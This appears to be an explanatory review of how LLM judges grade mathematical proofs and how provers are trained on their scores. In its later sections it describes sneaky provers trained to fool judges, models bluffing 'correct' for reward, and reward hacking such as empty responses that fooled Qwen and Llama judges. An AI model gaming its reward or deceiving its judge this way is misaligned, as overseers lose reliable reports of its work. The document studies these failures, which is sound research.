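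The gain on ProofBench may come partly from training that resembled the benchmark. Qu and colleagues modeled their grading schemes on ProofBench's and adapted the judge's instructions from it, so the prover may have learned what that style of grading rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, where a well-presented but wrong solution gets no credit. Some of the gain may also come from finishing more often, since reinforcement learning reduced the number of attempts that never ended, a problem imitation had caused.

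Imitation may also have left less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. In an earlier experiment, Qu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the starting model without imitation, and its scores rose on both proof benchmarks. DeepSeekMath-V2, the teacher that QED-Nano imitated, had also learned from a judge's scores. So some of the benefit credited to imitation in the table may come from reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

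Another weakness is that Gemini both graded the proofs and wrote the grading schemes for training. An experienced member of the team checked a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini on most problems, but found its grades slightly too high at times. The largest disagreement was over a long calculation for a geometry problem, which Gemini had rated highly and the team member considered wrong.

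The Nemotron experiments compare imitation and reinforcement learning more directly, because Moshkov and colleagues applied each separately to the same starting model. Each version then searched for proofs on 30 problems, acting as both prover and judge. Three outside models graded the results out of 210 points.

| Version | First round, accepted proofs | Eight rounds, accepted proofs | Eight rounds, best proof of every problem |
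|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Imitation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

After one round of search, the model trained by imitation led the starting model by 36 points, and the one trained by reinforcement learning led it by 13. After seven more rounds, the imitation model's lead had nearly disappeared. The reinforcement learning model finished 18 points ahead of the starting model, mostly because it produced better proofs for problems on which its judge had accepted nothing. Search improved results far more than either kind of training, raising the starting model's score for accepted proofs from 34 to 145.

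The 18-point lead is worth less than three full solutions, and each figure comes from one run, so the lead is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is better than imitation. The choice of problems may also have favored the trained versions. Moshkov and colleagues chose the 30 problems partly by how the starting model had done on them, and included ten it had failed to solve. The first-round scores also depend on how strictly each version judges its own proofs, because a correct proof that it rejects counts as zero.

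Imitation and search can produce a strong prover without reinforcement learning on proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model that learned to write and check proofs from about 816,000 examples generated by a DeepSeek model. The team used reinforcement learning for other skills, such as programming and following instructions, but describe no stage that rewards proofs. With DeepSeek's style of search, the model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems. A former IMO gold medalist on the team graded five of the six solutions, and a language model graded the other, a long calculation that would have been hard for a person to check. On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, five rounds of search raised the model's score from 40.7 to 53.4, as graded by a DeepSeek model.

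Reinforcement learning may still be worthwhile if it teaches a prover to solve different problems than imitation does. When Moshkov and colleagues combined first-round proofs from their two trained versions, their judge accepted solutions to 18 of the 30 problems. Seven of these came only from the version trained by reinforcement learning and five only from the one trained by imitation. Doubling the reinforcement learning version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the outside graders' total from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the imitation version instead took about as much compute and raised the total to 159.

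## How often judges accept wrong proofs

Researchers often measure a judge by its accuracy, the share of proofs on which its verdict matches that of human experts. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training, because it treats accepting a wrong proof and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, and because it depends on how many of the test proofs are correct.

### Why average accuracy misleads

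In the earlier example of 1,000 proofs, 5% were correct, and the judge accepted 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. In general, if p is the share of proofs that are correct, T the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, and F its false-positive rate, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32%.

A judge that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 95% instead of 90%, but it would teach the prover nothing.

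On a test where half of the proofs are correct, the same judge looks excellent because 90% of the proofs it accepts are correct. To reach 90% with the weaker prover, it would have to lower its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.5%. Accepting every correct proof would hardly help, since still only 34% of the rewarded proofs would be correct. A stricter judge that accepts 45% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones would raise that figure to 70%.

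*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives a real example of the problem. Experts passed 94 of the 435 proofs in ProofBench, the collection that Ma and colleagues assembled, so a program that failed every proof would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time. The paper therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

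Kappa is 0 for a judge that rejects everything and 1 for a perfect judge. The inexpensive judges in the paper scored between 0.61 and 0.73 on ProofBench. Kappa is fairer than accuracy, but it also changes with the share of proofs that are correct. The judge in the example above has a kappa of 0.80 when half of the proofs are correct and 0.43 when 5% are. It is therefore better to report the two error rates separately, although many studies don't.

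### Tests on contest proofs

In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of them correct. GPT-5 agreed most often with the human label, 89.3% of the time with one judgment and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. Since two human experts agreed on 90.4% of proofs, the team concluded that language models could judge proofs about as well as people. Some models did much worse. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

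These accuracy figures combine false positives and false negatives, which affect training differently. GPT-5's single judgments were wrong on about 31 proofs. If all of these were false positives, it accepted about 17% of the wrong proofs, and if all were false negatives, it accepted none. Accuracy was lower on 560 solutions to undergraduate problems from the Putnam competition, where GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

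*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, IMO-GradingBench, with 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human experts marked each solution from 0 to 7, and the benchmark sorts the solutions into four classes of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. Random guessing would therefore be right about 25% of the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think, which had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, graded only 50% of such proofs correctly.

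That figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 89%, because with four classes, mistaking an almost correct proof for a correct one counts as much against the judge as giving a worthless proof full marks. A fairer contrast is with another experiment by Luong and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared final answers with an answer key. It accepted one of 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of 525 right ones. No judge of proofs has been nearly this accurate on a comparable test.

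These 2025 results are now mostly of historical interest, but a test from October 2026 also found large grading errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that matched specific deductions in the marking schemes. Experts graded the 48 solutions. The study measured agreement with a version of kappa in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model scored 0.53 without them.

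Some models also gave marks that were much too high. With the reference and the scheme, Gemini 3 Pro overrated solutions by an average of 1.4 points and Kimi K2.5 by 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underrated them by 0.6. The test is small, and planted errors may be unusually hard to spot because the mathematics around them is correct and polished. The test is still relevant to training, because a prover trained to imitate good proofs may also make mistakes in otherwise polished text.

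### Tests on university-level proofs

Kong and colleagues report the two error rates separately for 888 university-level proofs, which experts checked from beginning to end. The table shows the rates for some of the judges they tested in July 2026.

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
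| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The best judge accepted more than a quarter of the wrong proofs. If 5% of a prover's proofs were correct and GPT-5.5 judged them with the same error rates, only about 13% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs because they were hard to judge. Much of the difference between models comes from how strict they are, which a prompt can change. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than twice as many wrong proofs as GPT-5.5, but it rejected far fewer correct ones.

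Kong and colleagues also sorted the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by type of error. Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations, accounted for 74. Another 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or an incorrect reference to an earlier step. Eleven had the wrong aim or misread the problem, and one relied on an unsupported assumption or a misapplied theorem. The weaker model Intern-S2 accepted 251 wrong proofs, with a similar mix of errors. These counts don't show which type is hardest to catch, because they also depend on how often each type occurred in the test.

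The Open Proof Corpus includes a reasoning error that is easy to miss because every formula looks plausible and the conclusion is the one the problem asks for. Its human graders caught the error. DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a certain quantity is at least 2. It showed that the quantity is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concluded that the quantity is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the argument doesn't establish that bound.

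In 94 of 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious mistake.

### Tests on research mathematics

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests models on lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. A program extracts lemmas from new research papers and adds the definitions needed to understand them. A model then writes a proof, and a judge accepts or rejects it. In the first round, in September 2025, each model judged its own proofs. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 83% of those by GPT-5, 80% by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

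These figures measure the share of accepted proofs that are correct, not the false-positive rate. Gemini accepted only 7% of its proofs. If a third of those were wrong, about 2.3% of all its proofs were wrong but accepted. Unless it also rejected many correct proofs, its false-positive rate was only 2% to 3%. Even that low rate made a third of the accepted proofs wrong, because so few of the proofs were correct. The estimate is rough, since experts reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model.

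In the April 2026 round, three judges evaluated GPT-5.5's proofs of 120 lemmas. GPT-5.5 itself accepted 49, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. Gemini therefore accepted at least 30 proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, and one of the two judges must be wrong about each of these. The choice of judge also determined which model looked like the better prover. GPT-5.5 accepted 41% of its own proofs and 31% of Gemini's, while Gemini accepted 69% of its own proofs and 66% of GPT-5.5's. Peyronnet and colleagues expect the newer judges to be at least as reliable as the old ones, but experts had not yet checked the newer judges' verdicts.

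First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has more thorough human grading. Its problems come from the contributors' unpublished research. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers did not grade solutions to the first set, but they designed the second as a formal benchmark, which they prepared and graded between March and June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 solutions to the benchmark's ten problems, and that at least two specialists refereed each solution.

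Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the paid graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard that journals call "accept with minor revisions." Some proofs were so close to this standard that the best system's score was either six or seven out of ten. An expert label of "correct" or "wrong" for a research proof can therefore be partly a matter of opinion, and some apparent errors by judges may be disagreements about how serious a flaw must be to make a proof wrong.

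The best system, ProofCouncil, can consult several other models when it gets stuck. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that referees accepted six of its proofs and rejected two, so access to other models did not prevent it from submitting wrong proofs. The system cost about $350 per problem, while single queries to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 each and solved four problems.

A third set of problems, released in October 2026, penalized false positives more heavily. A wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank solution or a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial scored zero. ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and three other systems passed four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* notes that these results aren't directly comparable with those of the second set because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

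### Checking a proof in separate pieces

A judge reading a long proof has to keep track of many definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Barkallah and colleagues try to make this easier with pseudo-formalization, which rewrites the proof as a series of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises and its conclusion and proves one from the other. The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others, and it can't contain a circular argument. The method has four steps:

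1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. The same model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of any other modules it uses, which it assumes to be correct.
3. The model reads all the reported errors and decides which ones matter, given how strict the user wants it to be.
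4. The program repeats the process several times and combines the errors found.

One proof for a 2024 IMO problem shows how this can help. An early result established that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly treated this as proof that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it satisfies the early result but has members of opposite sign. The rewritten proof put the exact statement of the early result next to the argument that used it, and the judge caught the mistake.

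There is independent evidence that isolating a step can help. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), models wrote proofs in a very simple formal language and often made errors that they could recognize when shown the same inference on its own.

Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a judge that reads the original proof. On 200 contest proofs from Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. In a second test, on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, pseudo-formalization found more of the errors, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both tests used the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Pseudo-formalization kept its advantage with the full GPT-5.4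 on part of the second test.

The third test used solutions from the second First Proof set. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system's error-filled solutions and kept only the proofs on which the referees clearly agreed. This gave 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the ordinary judge found 54% of the errors and pseudo-formalization found 66%. About three quarters of the errors each method reported were real.

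This result is encouraging, but the difference is only three errors, and GPT-5.5 itself determined which reports matched the referees'. The test also doesn't give a false-positive rate for whole proofs, because a judge can miss one error and still reject the proof for another. The test included only three correct proofs, so it gives little information about false rejections.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking the modules separately. In the contest test, the judge did worse when it read the whole rewritten proof at once than with the full method, but still better than when it read the original, so some of the gain comes from the clearer presentation. As with translation into Lean, the model may also silently repair a mistake in the original proof while rewriting it. The comparison in the first step reduces this risk, but it relies on the same model to detect the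 change.

### Mistakes that judges share

Running a judge several times catches more errors only if its mistakes differ between runs. If each judgment independently has a 50% chance of accepting a certain wrong proof, 16 judgments will all accept it only about once in 65,000 attempts. But if the judge is unable to detect the proof's flaw, all 16 will accept it every time.

Let a be the chance that a single judgment accepts a particular wrong proof. The false-positive rate for one judgment is the average of a over all wrong proofs. If n independent judgments must all accept a proof, the rate becomes the average of aⁿ. Consider two judges that each have a false-positive rate of 10% for one judgment. One has a 10% chance of accepting any wrong proof, while the other always accepts the same tenth of wrong proofs and always rejects the rest. Requiring two acceptances lowers the first judge's rate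 to 1%, but the second judge's rate stays at 10% however many acceptances are required. A benchmark that uses one judgment per proof doesn't reveal this difference, because both judges have the same expected false-positive rate on it.

On the First Proof solutions, additional runs of the ordinary GPT-5.5 judge found almost no new errors, which suggests that blind spots are common in research mathematics. If each run had an independent 54% chance of finding each error, four runs would find about 96% of them. With pseudo-formalization, additional runs raised the share found from 66% to 71%. Repeated runs of the ordinary judge did find more errors in the contest proofs and the research papers.

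Ospanov and colleagues also found that repeating judgments helped little. When the judge had the marking scheme and a reference solution, a majority vote of 16 judgments improved agreement with experts by only about 5% over a single judgment, probably in part because their settings made the runs unusually similar. Changing the judge's task helped some models more. Their method, MABGrader, has the model write an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair these arguments are, concentrating on the most promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts was 0.45 with either one judgment or 16 votes, but 0.63 with MABGrader. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on open problems.

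A judge may also miss the kinds of errors that the prover makes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, Gemini judged 79.4% correctly and o3 judged 85.9% correctly. On o3's proofs, Gemini judged 91.6% correctly and o3 only 76.9%. Each model judged the other's proofs more accurately than the model that wrote them did, so the pattern can't simply be due to one model writing proofs that are harder to judge. This is a concern for systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, in which the prover and the judge are developed from the same model.

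Using a different model as the judge avoids this problem only if that model makes different mistakes. Nemotron's judges overrated two proofs at the 2026 IMO, for Problems 3 and 6, and so did the outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the resulting gap of about two points to a blind spot that language models share when judging proofs.

The gap is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Nemotron scored 28 points on the other four problems, so the judges gave these two proofs about four points in total instead of two. Human experts often differ by a point on partly correct work. Nemotron's judges also had not unanimously accepted either proof, and the system submitted them because it had found nothing better.

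On one problem from the system's development, three versions of Nemotron judged a proof eight times each, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks. The proof relied on a false claim about rearranging columns, and a counterexample shows that its final answer is wrong. The outside jury gave this proof 0 points, so the mistake was limited to the Nemotron models. But Moshkov and colleagues treated the jury's marks as correct when they measured how often their judges accept wrong proofs. Their measurements would miss any error that both the judges and the jury overlook, so the true false-positive rates may be higher.

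## Whether checking a proof is easier than writing one

A judge that misses some errors can still help a prover improve if it is better at recognizing good proofs than the prover is at writing them. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinctions between recognizing and recalling something in psychology and between checking and finding a solution in computer science. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

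The case for training on a judge's scores applies this idea to proofs. It assumes that a judge can reject a wrong proof by finding a single real error, while a prover has to get every step right. It also assumes that a proof is probably correct if extensive checking finds nothing wrong with it. If both are true, a judge that couldn't prove a theorem itself can still tell good attempts from bad ones, so training on its scores can improve a prover even if the judge is no stronger than the prover. Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2 on similar observations. They add that people can find errors without a reference solution, and that the effort needed to find an error measures a proof's quality. By that measure, a proof whose flaw turns up in one of 64 analyses is better than one whose flaw turns up in 60 of them.

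### Skipped steps

Checking a formal proof is easier than writing one because the prover has to search for the steps, while Lean only has to test each one against fixed rules. A prose proof omits some steps, which a judge may have to fill in. Suppose a proof includes the line "clearly, a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers." This is true, but it is a case of Fermat's last theorem, and a judge that hasn't learned the theorem would have to prove this case. False claims are sometimes much easier to check. A judge can refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n by trying n = 40, which gives 41².

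*ProofGap* (2026) builds a benchmark around this difficulty. It converts a written solution into a series of gaps of the form Γ ⊢ G, meaning "under the assumptions Γ, prove the goal G," and a model must supply a formal proof for each one. The solution counts as verified only when every gap has a proof. Checking a solution therefore means proving several smaller statements. These are usually easier to prove than the original problem because the writer has already chosen the approach, but a writer who skips the hardest step leaves most of the difficulty to the checker.

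Strict grading rules shift this work back to the prover. Mahdavi and colleagues tested one set of instructions that tells the judge to assume the prover can't derive a step it improperly calls trivial, so the judge only has to decide whether the step is obvious. Like other strict instructions, these may lead the judge to reject more correct proofs.

Using Lean to check prose has a similar drawback. Guo and colleagues had experts review 137 proofs written by people using their LeanSide feedback system. LeanSide rarely accepted wrong or incomplete proofs, but of the 56 that were fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. Some of these mistakes may come from the translation into Lean rather than from missing detail.

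### Finding an error and vouching for a proof

A judge that reports an error in a proof can point to it, but a judge that calls a proof correct has no comparable evidence to give. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how this difference affects training. In one of their tasks, a model had to decide whether a computer program was correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but tests can't confirm the answer "correct."

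Suppose a model receives a reward of r for a working counterexample and b for answering "correct," and the program computing the rewards doesn't check whether "correct" is true. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, looking for the bug in a faulty program earns pr on average, while answering "correct" always earns b. Training should therefore favor honest answers when pr is greater than b. For a model whose counterexamples work 73.5% of the time, r has to be more than about 1.36 times b.

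In experiments on logic problems, programs and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in constant bluffing. But too large a reward for finding errors caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not test prose proofs. Judges trained on expert labels avoid the problem, because the labels show which proofs are correct. The problem could return when a judge learns from new proofs that no expert has labeled, because the judge can then earn a reward for approving a proof whose flaw nobody has found.

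### Do models check better than they prove?

Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers had no generation-verification gap for proofs. These models often approved proofs with obvious flaws, and DeepSeek's prover also tended to approve its own proofs at first. DeepSeek had to create the gap by training a judge. Afterwards, the prover's self-assessments became informative. When it made 32 attempts at each problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the attempts it rated highest scored much better than average. DeepSeek's own judge did the scoring, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

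The experts' review of DeepSeek's contest proofs is better evidence that a proof is more likely to be correct if it passes many checks. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on most of the other problems the prover had identified the real flaws in its work. But passing every check is weaker evidence when few of the prover's proofs are correct, so repeated checking is least reassuring on the hardest problems.

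*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, was much better at judging contest solutions than at writing them. It wrote 72 of the benchmark's 200 solutions, and only four of those were entirely correct. When it judged all 200, its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones averaged 78%, where accepting everything would score 50%. Its scores imply that it judged about 98% of one group correctly and 59% of the other. The weaker judges in the study tended to accept too much, so it probably accepted about 41% of the wrong solutions, which would have made it a poor source of rewards. Even some of its correct rejections may have been for the wrong reason, because flagging any step counted as rejecting the solution.

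Kong and colleagues compared proving and checking on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven model versions tried to prove the theorems and judged 91 existing proofs of them. The table shows six of these versions. A rejection counts only if the judge's reasons were sound.

| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
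| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% |

A model can guess a verdict but not a proof, so comparing the columns doesn't show whether checking is easier. Kong and colleagues instead compared how the models ranked on the two tasks, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Proving had a correlation of only 0.21 with an overall measure of checking, 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs, and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. With so few models, only the 0.78 is clearly more than chance.

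This result is a problem for the idea that a weak prover can be a good judge, because rejecting wrong proofs is the skill that matters most on hard problems. Part of the correlation may reflect strictness instead of skill. GPT-5.5 rejected the most invalid proofs in the table, but it also failed to accept almost half of the valid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved fewer theorems than GPT-5.5, yet it rejected almost as many invalid proofs and accepted more valid ones, so proving ability is a rough guide to a model's value as a judge.

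Kong and colleagues also found that a model can avoid an error in its own proofs and still miss it in proofs it judges. In their larger set of problems, faulty reasoning and incomplete structure accounted for 30% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs but 88% of the wrong proofs it accepted. The comparison is loose, because the proofs it judged may have contained more errors of these kinds. But it suggests that judging needs its own training, as DeepSeek also concluded.

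### Surpassing the judge or learning from a stronger model

QED-Nano, the small prover that Qu and colleagues trained, appears to have overtaken GPT-OSS-20B, the model that judged its proofs. When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the problems itself, it scored 38.4% on ProofBench and 61.5% on problems with final answers. QED-Nano scored lower on both tests before reinforcement learning and about 6 points higher on both afterwards. The margins of error on ProofBench overlap, but the lead on final answers doesn't depend on proof grading.

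However, the judge had help from a stronger model. It used grading schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 66.7% on ProofBench, so its marks could pass some of Gemini's knowledge on to the prover. QED-Nano had also imitated DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 60.6%. In single attempts, it never matched either model. The experiment shows that a prover can overtake a judge that has good grading schemes, but it doesn't show that the prover would have learned as much without them. Training with the same judge and no schemes would help to show how much they contributed.

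DeepSeekMath-V2 is a better test because its developers don't describe using a stronger model to supply proofs or grading schemes. In each round, the prover started as a copy of the judge. The experts' scores in the early rounds taught the model how to judge but gave it no solutions to copy. The last two rounds used only automatic labels, so any improvement in them came largely from the model's own checking. Shao and colleagues don't give separate scores for those rounds, so the size of that improvement is unknown. Labeling a proof also took far more computation than a single attempt at writing one, because it required many analyses and checks of those analyses. A model may be able to learn from many of its own checks even if one check is no more reliable than one proof.

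*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also trains one model to both solve problems and judge its own solutions, but it rewards judgments for agreeing with a reference answer, so the training signal doesn't come only from the model itself. Without an outside reference, self-judging may eventually stop working. *The Future of Facts* describes a proposed "sharpening" mechanism, in which repeated self-improvement makes a model's generating and checking abilities converge. A prover would then make only errors that its judge can't detect, so all its proofs would get the same reward and GRPO would have no signal to learn from.

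### Prover-verifier games

A judge weaker than the prover needs proofs that it can follow. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed training for this directly, using a game. A judge tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and a stronger prover sends it a message arguing for "yes," whether or not that is true. The goal is a way of checking that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince the judge whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

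Anil and colleagues proved that the game reliably leads to sound and complete checking only if the judge commits to a method before it sees the question and the prover then responds. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the judge could use any information to recognize the cases where the answer is no. If the judge sees the question before choosing its method, it can choose the right answer and ignore the prover.

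The experiments used toy tasks, such as deciding whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the judge learned to look there. Judges trained only with helpful provers were easy to deceive.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. In each round, they trained a small judge to predict which solutions had the right answer. They then trained one larger model to act as both a helpful prover and a sneaky prover. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained the next round's judge on both kinds of solution.

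One late sneaky solution calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it included four gallons in the cost instead of three, and everything else followed correctly.

To find out whether the method also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Training the model only to get the right answer made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less heavily optimized ones. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as before training and were correct much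 more often.

This clarity reduced accuracy to about 60% for the model trained with the game, compared with 80% for a model trained on answers alone. Training was unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, and a judge the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings. If they are right, this is a risk for systems that develop the prover and the judge from one model.

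Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a small judge can check it. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. That last figure may be unusually low because the ordinary prover had to write its solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

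Their method would be harder to use for proofs. The rewritten solution only has to keep the original's final answer, so a rewritten proof could silently repair a false step and still reach the same conclusion. The judge's training also depends on known answers, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) contrasts such games with two simpler designs, in which no judge has to keep up with a prover that is learning to fool it. One trains a prover to satisfy a fixed checker that is guaranteed to be sound, and the other trains a judge for a fixed model.

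### Supervising work that people can't check

The same argument matters for work that people can't check unaided. Optimists expect AI judges to extend what people can supervise, because people may understand an error that a model points out even if they could never have found it themselves. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticism. Larger models also improved more at writing criticism than at writing summaries, which suggests that the gap between the two skills could grow as models improve. In the prover-verifier game, training a model to write solutions that satisfied a small judge also made the solutions easier for the human contractors to check.

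*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) takes the sceptical view, arguing that a reliable checker must be accurate, take little compute to run and be hard to fool, even by a model trained to do so. It says that only formal systems such as proof assistants, program execution and the rules of games meet all of these conditions, and that a model's ability is limited by its judge's ability to tell good work from bad. QED-Nano doesn't refute the claim about this limit, because it surpassed its judge at writing proofs, not at telling good ones from bad.

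The paper's own simulation gives a less pessimistic result, which suggests that even a mediocre judge is useful. If a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, using them to choose the best of many attempts gives roughly ρ times the improvement of a perfect judge. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 attempts, the simulated judge achieved 50.2% of that improvement. But the simulation keeps the correlation fixed, and training can lower it by steering the prover toward proofs that the judge overrates.

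The sceptics' case is stronger when nobody can confirm that a proof is correct. A person can act on an error that a model points out, but if the model reports none, the person has to trust that it hasn't missed any. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers throughout training. They suggest that a model trained to write clear solutions to these might also write clearly when the answer isn't known, but they did not test this and trained on only one set of grade-school problems.

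## How a model in training finds flaws in its judge

Training can make a judge less reliable because it makes the answers the judge accepts more common, including the wrong ones. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching rise in true quality, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

A flaw in a judge is a kind of wrong response that it tends to accept. A model exploits the flaw if it learns during training to produce that kind of response more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with an obvious flaw. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the checker looked only at the last pair. A response with only that pair correct could earn as much as a fully correct one. The flaw existed before training began, but it could do harm only if the model produced such responses. Nobody could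 tell from the rewards alone whether it was doing so, which is one reason exploitation is hard to detect.

### Responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that exposed a flaw in the judge. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judging each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them were the same short phrase, of the kind that normally introduces a solution, with nothing after it. The judge rated about 90% of the responses correct.

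The team then tested a range of judges on ten responses of this type. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others announced a solution without giving one. A judge given the reference answer should reject them all. On average across five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on normal responses, with a kappa of 0.88.

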